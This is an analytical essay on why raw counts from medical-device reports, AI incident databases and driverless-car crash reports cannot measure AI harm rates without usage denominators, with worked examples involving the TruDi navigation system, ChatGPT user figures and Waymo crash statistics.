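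Recall counts also lack a denominator. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors to launch products quickly may be responsible. A simpler explanation is that publicly traded companies tend to be larger and sell more. When a product has more customers, someone is more likely to notice a fault, and a recall covers more units. The study doesn't include the sales figures needed to distinguish between these explanations.

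Of the 43 recalled devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, only 14 had a matching report in MAUDE, so someone relying on those reports alone would have missed two-thirds of the recalled devices. Another seven appeared only in a collection of safety notices from European regulators, and 22 appeared in neither.

Reports were still useful. Companies had recalled 27% of the devices with a MAUDE report and 3.4% of those without one. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap, 39% versus 4%. Some of the gap may arise because widely used devices get both more reports and more recalls, and because a recall prompts people to report. But the gap is large enough that it is reasonable to look first at devices with reports, as long as nobody assumes the others are safe.

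### A surgical device before and after AI

Reports on medical software have been rising for years. In *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, Ceross and Bergmann (2021) found 215 reports on stand-alone software between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. Software reports had grown faster than the number of software products. Ceross and Bergmann thought this might be because companies were releasing software too early or because people were getting better at reporting.

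A device that gains AI after it goes on sale seems to offer a cleaner test, because we can compare the reports from before and after the change. The Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News describes one such device, the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Until then the FDA had received eight reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. In the roughly four years afterwards it received at least 100, and at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.

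That is an increase from about 2.7 reports a year to about 25, or roughly ninefold. Chance can't plausibly explain it. The 95% interval for a count of eight runs from about 3.5 to 15.8, so even the upper end would be only about 5 reports a year. But the investigation gives no figures for sales or operations, and what the increase means depends on them:

| If the number of operations per year... | Reports per operation... |
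|---|---|
| stayed the same | rose about ninefold |
| tripled | rose about threefold |
| grew tenfold | fell slightly |

Tenfold growth is conceivable for a new product, especially since the years before the change include 2020, when hospitals postponed many non-urgent operations. Even if reports per operation did rise, the cause could be more complete reporting. Lawsuits can prompt more reports, and two patients who had strokes sued, alleging that the AI had contributed to their strokes.

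The injuries are more worrying, but the comparison is weaker because it starts from a single case. At a rate of one injury in three years, we would expect about 1.3 in four years with the same use. If use had grown fivefold, we would expect about 6.7, and ten would not be surprising. The two strokes are also not independent evidence, since according to the lawsuits the same surgeon performed both operations.

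Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. One lawsuit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the change. Reuters couldn't verify the lawsuits' claims, and the FDA's reports don't show which side is right. It is also unclear whether the AI helped show where the instruments were. Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

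To find out whether the AI made operations more dangerous, researchers would need:

- the number of TruDi operations each month since the system went on sale, and what kind of operations they were
- the software version in each operation, and whether the surgeon used the AI features
- the date of each reported event, rather than the date the report arrived, with duplicates merged
- the same figures for a similar navigation system that didn't add AI

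Sales figures would be a poor substitute for the number of operations, because one navigation system, like a surgical robot, can be used in many operations. Hospital records would be better if they identify the system and its version.

With such records, researchers could compare similar patients at the same hospitals. Suppose serious injuries happened in 4 of every 10,000 operations with the AI features on and in 1 of every 10,000 with them off. With enough operations to rule out chance, that difference would be good evidence against the AI features, even if nobody could say which injuries they had caused.

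## Do the FDA's problems carry over to AI incident databases?

The FDA's four reasons for not treating its device reports as rates (missing reports, errors, unverified causes and unknown use) apply to the AI databases too. On most other points the AIID and the OECD's AIM are in a weaker position than MAUDE:

| | MAUDE | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report | Yes, for manufacturers, importers and hospitals | None | None |
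| Who supplies the records | Mostly manufacturers | Contributors and editors, mainly from news stories | Software that scans the news |
| What one entry covers | One report, which may summarise many events | One incident, with one victim or thousands | A group of articles about one happening |
| Product and version | Usually the product, not always the exact version | Developer and deployer if known, few technical details | Whatever the articles mention |
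| Duplicates | Several parties may report the same event | Editors merge them | Software merges them, but late articles can start a new entry |
| Proof of cause | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| Knowledge of use | None | None | None, only the share of AI news about incidents and hazards |

Under-reporting is harder to uncover when companies have no legal duty to report. Endovascular Technologies committed a crime when it withheld reports, and its employees could alert the FDA. An AI company that doesn't report a failure usually breaks no law, because the few AI reporting laws are narrow. Investigators therefore have little reason to look for the missing reports.

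People who report AI incidents also know less than those who report device failures. A manufacturer can examine a broken device that a hospital returns, while someone who submits a case to the AIID often knows only what a journalist wrote. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AIID, and only 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%) of them.

Because so few people contribute, their interests affect the totals. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the 962 incidents that the AIID held in March 2025 in *From Incidents to Insights*. Seven concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. The researchers suspect that police technology is prominent partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. The number of articles attached to an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, is also a poor measure of public attention.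 One prolific submitter told the researchers that the search for articles ends when new ones stop adding anything interesting or when time runs out.

A device normally has its maker's name on it, but Richards and colleagues found that neither the developer nor the deployer (whoever put the system to use) was known for 9.4% of the AIID's incidents. Deepfakes were involved in 80% of those incidents. It is hard to calculate a product's harm rate when the product can't be identified.

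Causes are harder to establish too. An AI system caused a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened had the system behaved differently. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it may be impossible to find out whether that is true, even when reporting is mandatory. An engineer can examine a cracked catheter, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so an investigator may never reproduce the answer that did the damage.

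Another difference is that people sometimes use AI to cause harm on purpose, which they rarely do with a heart valve. The FDA mostly has to determine whether a product failed, but in a deepfake scam the product worked as the scammer wanted. The share of AIID incidents that people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the AIID's entries.

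The AIID does have one clear advantage, which is that its editors remove duplicates.

### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues name six steps between a harm and a database entry: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. A pedestrian's death caused by a driverless car is much more likely to get through all six than the harm in their own example, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country marks down everyone who lives in certain postcodes.

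Harms that exist only as a pattern across many decisions tend to go undetected. Everyone at the scene notices a crash, but a rejected loan applicant sees only one refusal and can't compare it with the decisions on other applicants. Companies' own monitoring doesn't catch everything either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure can't include incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

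**Attribution.** The borrower may blame the bank's staff. A woman who sends money to a caller with her grandson's voice may think a good mimic fooled her. Victims also sometimes blame AI for a fraud that a human mimic carried out, which adds false cases to the count.

Many harms leave no record that an outsider could check. At a high school in New Jersey, students allegedly circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Some students and staff said they had seen the pictures in private chats, but the police recovered none. The case became public because parents organised and the press covered it. If the families had kept quiet, there might have been nothing to include in an incident database.

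**Disclosure.** Sometimes a record exists but its owner has reasons not to share it. In his talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), who started the AIID, said that a catalogue of failures helps a company improve its product but is also a product-liability problem. Doctors have similar fears. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports as evidence. Failures inside companies are therefore likely to go unreported at this stage, as are cases that embarrass the victim.

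**Capture** requires a journalist to write about the harm and a contributor or program to then find the article. AIM probably misses fewer cases than the AIID at this stage because it scans so many articles, but it can't find harms that no outlet reported. The AIID's articles are almost all in English, which counts against the borrowers. Capture can also be slow. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for the AIID's driverless-car incidents, so the latest months will tend to look safer than they were.

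**Scope.** Finally, the case has to fit the database's definition. The crash fits easily because it has a date and a victim, but the credit model has been doing harm for years and nobody can say when it started. Editors sometimes accept such cases anyway. The AIID has an entry on YouTube allegedly recommending more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election, although it isn't clear that this harmed any particular viewer.

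Because some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others, the mix of harms in a database is a poor guide to the mix in the world. Suppose that 90% of fatal driverless-car crashes are recorded, but only one in 100,000 unfair credit decisions is. One entry of each kind would then correspond to about one fatal crash and 100,000 unfair decisions.

MAUDE has the same weakness in a milder form. Manufacturers know where to send reports and the law defines which events qualify, so fewer cases are lost at the capture and scope stages. The cases missing from the FDA's data are mainly lost at earlier stages, such as disclosure, where the hospitals in GAO's 1980s survey lost many of their cases.

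### One entry, one victim or thousands

Each entry in the AIID adds one to the total, however much harm it describes. One entry concerns two Canadians who fell for a phone scam in which the caller imitated their son's voice. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of the families' children went into foster care, and the government resigned.

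A rule of one entry per victim would be hard to apply. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AIID and the categories it uses, explain that nobody knows exactly when the Dutch algorithm began to affect decisions, or when the harm to the families can be said to have ended. Journalists also merge events into larger stories. The AIID has one entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and others for whole Russian disinformation campaigns that contain many fakes. It lists individual Tesla crashes but also has an entry for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, so some of those crashes may be in the database twice.

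The yearly count and the amount of harm can move in opposite directions. A database might have ten entries one year, each with one victim, and eight the next, seven with one victim each and one with 5,000. The count would fall by 20% while the number of victims rose from 10 to 5,007.

MAUDE's summary reports at least include the number of events they cover. To get a similar count from the AIID, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate a range for the number of harms in each entry, which is why their total for chatbots and self-harm was so uncertain.

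Software makes this problem worse because millions of people can use the same flawed version on the same day. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues proposed filing repeats of a known incident as "variants". Four years later, Sidhu and colleagues still list as open problems whether repeats should count as one incident or many, and how to count a harm spread across many people.

The best unit to count depends on the reader. An engineer fixing a fault doesn't need a thousand copies of the same report, but a legislator assessing the total harm needs to know that there were a thousand victims. A database could serve both by counting faults, events and victims separately, with a range where the exact number is unknown.

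### What AI companies can count

Usage data could be much easier to collect for AI than for medical devices. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count conversations by day and by model version without asking anyone else for the figures. The feasibility objection to the FDA's baseline reports therefore has little force for a hosted chatbot.

The same logs contain evidence of some of the harms. Sidhu and colleagues describe automated classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, followed by slower checks on stored conversations. A company could use such checks to estimate how many of a million medical conversations contain a dangerous dose, without waiting for a complaint. This would be a form of active surveillance in which the same logs supply both the numerator and the denominator.

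But it would measure bad answers rather than injuries, because the log doesn't show whether the user took the dose. To find that out, the company would have to follow up with users or link its logs to health records, and both raise privacy problems.

AI developers also can't see much of how their models are used. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects experts' views on this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One difficulty is that developers don't know how customers use a model unless the customers monitor it and tell them. If a company builds both a tutoring app and a debt-collection service on the same model, the developer can count the requests but may not know how many came from each. Contracts that protect customers' privacy may prevent the information from being shared further. Employers can't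 see all AI use either, because staff use AI tools through personal accounts and on their own phones.

Use is even harder to measure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer receives no log. Downloads would be a poor substitute, since one copy might serve a million people and another might never run. For deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight popular projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months. But a star is little more than a bookmark, so the count could include thousands of curious programmers who never make a video and miss the thousands of videos that a single scammer could make with one copy.

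Misuse adds a different problem because the users hide what they do. As Mengesha and colleagues put it, attackers "declare nothing", and failed attacks go unreported. Suppose scammers make ten times as many cloned-voice calls as last year, but people have become more suspicious and each call is half as likely to succeed. The number of victims rises fivefold. Someone who sees only the number of victims can't distinguish this from a fivefold rise in calls with the same success rate, although only the first case suggests that public warnings are helping.

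When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they concluded that the data couldn't support a classification. They got a result for voice-clone fraud only by using a denominator they call weak, the number of people scammers could target rather than the number actually targeted.

The quality of usage data varies widely across AI systems. A hosted chatbot can have better data than almost any medical device, but there may never be any for a deepfake tool that runs on a criminal's laptop. For such tools, it may make more sense to measure total harm, for example by surveying the public about fraud, than to estimate a rate per use.

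### Dividing incidents by chatbot users

What happens if we ignore these gaps and divide anyway? Mengesha and colleagues collected figures for ChatGPT's weekly users: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth within each year followed a straight line, the average was about 220 million in 2024 and 575 million in 2025, which is 2.6 times as many. The AIID's count grew from 233 to 362:

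- **2024:** 233 incidents ÷ 220 million users ≈ 1.06 per million
- **2025:** 362 incidents ÷ 575 million users ≈ 0.63 per million

The ratio fell by 41%, and it would be easy to turn this into a headline about AI becoming safer. But the result depends almost entirely on which incidents go on top. Here is the same calculation with the counts of chatbot self-harm cases that Mengesha and colleagues found:

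| Incidents | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Growth ÷ growth in users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AIID incidents | 233 | 362 | 1.55 | 0.59 |
| AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm | 2 | 12 | 6 | 2.3 |
| AIM matches on the same subject | 8 | 77 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| AIM matches without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.1 |

With one denominator, we can get anything from a 41% fall to an almost fourfold rise. None of these numbers is a harm rate.

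The most obvious fault in the first row is that the numerator and denominator don't match. Many AIID incidents involve cars, facial recognition or deepfakes, and an increase in ChatGPT users doesn't create more opportunities for a driverless car to hit someone. The other rows match better, but they still divide US cases by worldwide users.

The number of weekly users is also a rough measure of exposure. Someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as someone who confides in the chatbot for hours every night. If the average user had twice as many conversations in 2025, exposure would have grown about fivefold instead of 2.6-fold.

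Even with a perfect match and a perfect count of conversations, the ratio would depend on both the harm rate and the probability that a harm is reported. A 41% fall in the share of harms reported would produce the first row even if safety hadn't changed.

A subtler problem is that the number of entries may barely rise as the number of users grows. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot harms one user in 100,000. It harms 10 people if the chatbot has 1 million users, and 1,000 if it has 100 million. If the database's editors treat the flaw as one incident, there is one entry in both cases. Entries per million users then fall by 99% as the chatbot grows, although the risk to each user is unchanged. If a database merges repeated incidents, dividing its entries by the number of users will tend to make any fast-growing product look safer.

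Late entries matter less here. The editors are still adding cases from 2025, but that year's total would have to reach about 609 for its ratio to equal 2024's.

### Measurement or learning?

The people who run the AIID don't claim that it measures risk. Abraham and colleagues, McGregor among them, say outright that it can't without data on use and reporting. In the talk, McGregor argued for using a "miles traveled basis" to judge whether a technology is getting safer. So the critics and the editors agree on the weak form of the objection to raw counts.

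Readers may still treat the database as a measurement. In 2026 a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later a Guardian headline said such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale, and attributed this to a "study". Abraham and colleagues present this as a warning about their own side. They propose that expert panels declare whether a type of harm is in a rare, expanding, endemic or other phase, using the counts together with everything else they know. This is more honest than presenting a trend line alone. However, the phases are defined partly by the rate of incidents relative to exposure, so the experts have to guess the exposure where nobody has measured it.

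Charts of percentages can mislead in the same way. According to the MIT tracker's summary, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness has been falling since 2021. A surge in deepfake scams would lower that share even if the number of capability and robustness failures stayed the same, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean AI is becoming more reliable. The MIT AI Risk Repository advises readers to treat its trends as indicative and to check them by other means.

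NIST's report, by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and is more about what is missing than about what the databases show. One participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". Rao and colleagues also note that each database uses its own criteria and that there is no central body to report to. These are the opinions of practitioners and earlier authors rather than new measurements, but they match what Mengesha and colleagues found when they looked at how the two databases work.

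Wei and Heim criticise the independent databases for different reasons. They call them good first steps towards seeing the risks, but think the databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the details needed to prevent a repeat. Of the nine safety-critical industries they reviewed, eight have reporting systems beyond independent databases. The most admired is US aviation's voluntary system, which has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, and since NASA doesn't regulate airlines, pilots have less reason to fear punishment. When the US railways copied the system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, so it is doubtful whether AI companies would take part in something similar.

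Official reporting would help with learning, and it would probably raise the reporting probability, but it wouldn't supply a denominator.

Richards and colleagues are harsher about the AIID's original purpose, which was to help developers learn from past incidents. They accept that news stories seldom contain enough technical detail for that, and that the database is not a "map" of the incidents in the world. But they are more hopeful about using it to study how people react when AI does harm, which they argue it does record. The editors had tagged responses in 48 incidents. These were supposed to be official statements from the companies responsible, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% were not. Many instead recorded what victims, schools and lawmakers did. Incidents with no identifiable culprit, mostly deepfakes, seemed to produce the strongest demands for new laws.

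The selection problem still partly affects this use of the database. A harm that angers parents and prompts a new bill is more likely to make the news, so we can't use the AIID to estimate how often victims get any response. It is better evidence of how a response develops once there is one, and Richards and colleagues mostly compare similar cases.

The case for collecting incidents is strongest when the aim is to find out what can go wrong. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for an official reporting system because many risks may become apparent only after an AI system is in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that incident reporting can pick up harms that regulators hadn't thought to look for. As with the expired catheters, a report can be useful even when the rate of incidents is unknown. For example, the AIID has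 an entry on a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders, and any other helpline can test its own chatbot for this before launch.

For this purpose, detailed investigations are more useful than a large number of reports. Richards and colleagues describe a study by Macrae that identified 24 sources of risk behind a single crash, the first in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae could do this because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. Most AIID entries have no such investigation behind them, and adding another hundred short news stories wouldn't supply the missing detail.

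Learning and measurement are harder to separate when somebody has to set priorities. Suppose the helpline has time before launch either to stop its chatbot from recommending diets or to make it better at recognising suicidal callers, but not both. Incident reports can show that both failures happen and roughly how bad each can be. To compare the expected harm, the helpline also needs to know how often each failure occurs per thousand conversations, which it would have to get from tests or its own logs.

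## What do driverless-car crashes show once miles are counted?

Exposure is better measured for driving than for any other use of AI. Miles are an obvious unit, cars record them automatically, and police have kept records of human crashes for decades. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls driving "the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist". Santoro also says regulators can compare crash rates across companies, but US regulators mostly can't, because they require companies to report crashes but not miles.

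### What the US crash-reporting order collects

Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers *automated driving systems*, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and *driver assistance*, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so companies must still report a crash if the system was switched off just before impact.

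NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which are stricter for automated driving:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report |
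| Other property damage, usually above $1,000 | Report monthly | No report |

A company that fails to report crashes on time and truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. Driverless cars also carry sensors that record their crashes. Companies therefore probably report close to 100% of injury crashes, a far higher share than any AI incident database captures. Before June 2025, companies also had to report much smaller bumps, so a fall in reports after that date wouldn't be evidence of safer cars.

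NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. The agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that one company may report more crashes than another simply because it has more vehicles covering many more miles. In an earlier summary, NHTSA wrote that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

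The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, sent NHTSA a letter asking it to close this gap by requiring monthly mileage by location (IIHS, 2026). For now, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other companies don't, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

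### Waymo's crash rates

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most:

| Crashes involving... | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes, actual and expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
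|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 and 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 and 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 and 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts here follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

The number of injury crashes can rise while the rate per mile falls. Between Waymo's December 2025 and June 2026 figures, the running total of injury crashes rose by half, from about 122 to 183, but the miles rose by 59%, so the rate fell from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles.

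Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a much smaller reduction of 48%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by IIHS researchers, supports the same conclusion. In about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, the researchers counted 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

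The study also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars from behind, but that result is also compatible with no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

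### How much depends on crashes that people don't report?

About a third of injury crashes among human drivers never reach the police, while Waymo has to report even minor injuries. Waymo corrects for this by raising the injury crash rate for human drivers. If police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, the true number is the police figure divided by 0.68, or about 1.47 times that figure.

We can undo this correction to see how much it matters. We can also replace Waymo's benchmark with the police-reported injury rate from the IIHS study, which covers whole urban areas and doesn't give extra weight to the places where Waymo drives most:

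| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| From the IIHS study | 1.49 | 55% |

The last row is unfair to Waymo because its rate of 0.67 includes minor injuries that many people wouldn't report, but Waymo still has a large advantage. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks aren't corrected for unreported crashes, and Waymo's rates are still 82% and 95% lower, respectively.

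In San Francisco, location matters more than under-reporting. Without the correction for under-reporting, Waymo's benchmark almost exactly matches the IIHS one in Phoenix (both 1.33) and Los Angeles (1.69 and 1.73), but in San Francisco it is 4.56, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. This is probably because Waymo's cars drive mostly in the dense parts of the city, where people crash more often, while the IIHS figure also covers the surrounding urban area. If so, Waymo's benchmark is fairer, but the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on how well the company adjusted for location.

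Teoh and colleagues took the opposite approach to under-reporting and removed minor crashes from Waymo's total. They read the descriptions of 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads and kept the 64 in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. With all 372 included, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 crashes per million miles, and its cars would have looked almost twice as dangerous as human drivers.

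The result depends on these judgements, but Waymo would match the human rate only if it had about 203 crashes, which means the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out. That seems unlikely, because police were involved in 16% of the crashes they excluded across all companies. Adding back 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

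Some other differences could also bias the comparison:

- **Empty cars.** Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles, so there were fewer people to injure. But Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.
- **Newer cars.** Human drivers have many old cars without modern safety features. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars seems to explain very little.
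- **Crashes and vehicles.** US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. The human baseline of 2.1 crashes per million miles in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) would make any robotaxi company look worse than it should.

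The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes sense for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace typical driving. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to meet, but there are no good figures on how many miles they drive.

### What can reports show about other companies?

Even without mileage, reports can show what kinds of crashes driverless cars have. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. Miles cancel out of these ratios, as usage does in the proportional reporting ratio for medical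 devices, so the ratios can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often. The results also mostly describe Waymo, which accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes.

Jang also used *quasi-induced exposure*, a method that estimates exposure from crash reports instead of mileage. The more a car is on the road, the more chances it has to be rear-ended, so the number of times this happens can stand in for mileage. When human drivers rear-end each other, each crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit, so the ratio is 1. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were rear-ended. The ratio could exaggerate their safety if they brake abruptly and so get hit more often, but Jang found no sign of that in the data.

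Companies' reporting and towing practices can mislead anyone who uses these reports. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, but Cruise, a former competitor, entered "remote". A researcher who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes from these years and one from another company. Companies also tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even when the damage is minor. In 791 crashes only the reporting company's vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle did. Using towing to measure severity would therefore overstate how serious the driverless crashes were.

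### Why miles aren't enough for driver assistance

Crash counts are even less reliable for driver assistance. Tesla has filed most of the driver-assistance crash reports, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Some cars also send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers may never learn of a crash unless the owner tells them. NHTSA notes that a company with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone.

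Knowing the miles solves only part of the problem. Carmakers sometimes advertise driver assistance in miles per crash, as Tesla has for years. Such figures can mislead because people use driver assistance mostly on motorways, which have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Motorway miles | Motorway crashes | City miles | City crashes | Miles per crash overall |
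|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With assistance | 90 million | 54 | 10 million | 50 | 960,000 |
| Without assistance | 30 million | 15 | 70 million | 280 | 340,000 |

Cars with assistance crash more often both on motorways (0.6 times per million miles, compared with 0.5 without assistance) and in cities (5 times, compared with 4). They seem almost three times as safe overall only because people use assistance mostly on motorways, where crashes are rare. If people used it on the same mix of roads as drivers without it, they would have 25% more crashes than those drivers.

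To avoid this error, researchers have to compare similar roads. Both Waymo studies exclude motorways from the human data too, which matters because 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on motorways.

The definition of a crash can distort the comparison just as much. Suppose a carmaker counts only its crashes with an airbag deployment but compares them with all police-reported crashes by human drivers. In the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks, human drivers have about 1.6 airbag crashes and 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore look 2.5 times safer.

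Miles per crash measure the combined performance of driver and system, which is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the car but doesn't show how the car would do without a driver. A driver who takes over just in time prevents a crash that would have counted against the system, and one who switches it off in heavy rain moves the hardest miles into the group driven without it. But IIHS notes that supervising a car is monotonous and that many drivers trust these systems too much, so assistance could also make drivers less attentive.

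Miles per crash are also harder to compare than crashes per mile. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over the same distance, while an equal gain from 750,000 to 1 million reduces it by only a quarter.

### How many miles would it take to compare deaths?

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about once per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles that the study covered. They were involved in none, but that would happen about a third of the time even if Waymo were no safer than human drivers.

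A company would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, by the rule of three, that its fatal-crash rate is below that of human drivers. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, about twice that distance, but the rule applies only if its cars have been in no fatal crashes, including those that someone else caused. If they have been in any, the count is harder to interpret, because we would expect about six over that distance at the human rate, and anything from 2 to 11 could easily happen by chance.

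To find out how many miles a company needs, we can first work out how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance. If the company's true crash rate is lower by a fraction *d*, the required number is roughly:

**E = ((1.96 + 0.84 × √(1 − d)) ÷ d)²**

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a 20% reduction, d is 0.2 and E is about 184. Dividing E by the human crash rate gives the miles:

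| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed if the true reduction is 20% | Miles needed if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 4.06 | 45 million | 6.4 million |
| Injury | 1.49 | 123 million | 18 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 8.3 billion | 1.2 billion |

Assessing the rate of fatal crashes takes about 184 times as many miles as assessing the rate of police-reported ones, because fatal crashes are about 184 times as rare. Waymo's published total grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would take about 40 years to reach 8.3 billion miles and nearly five years to reach 1.2 billion. Waymo will probably keep growing, but its software will also change, so the early miles will become less relevant to the cars on the road.

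The serious-injury figures, which include deaths, partly address this. Waymo had only 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Unless Waymo's serious crashes are much more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers, it probably has fewer fatal crashes too.

Splitting the data by city brings back the problem of small numbers. Waymo's figures for Atlanta show a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. Even at the human rate, there would be a 15% chance of seeing none.

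### Why other uses of AI are harder to measure

Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rates because a mile is a natural unit of use, its cars record the miles they drive, crashes are visible, and there are good records of human driving. Most other uses of AI lack at least one of these advantages.

A chatbot company can count conversations, but one may be about a recipe and the next about suicide, so the mix of conversations matters at least as much as the mix of roads does for driverless cars. Harms from chatbots and hiring systems are also much harder to detect than crashes.

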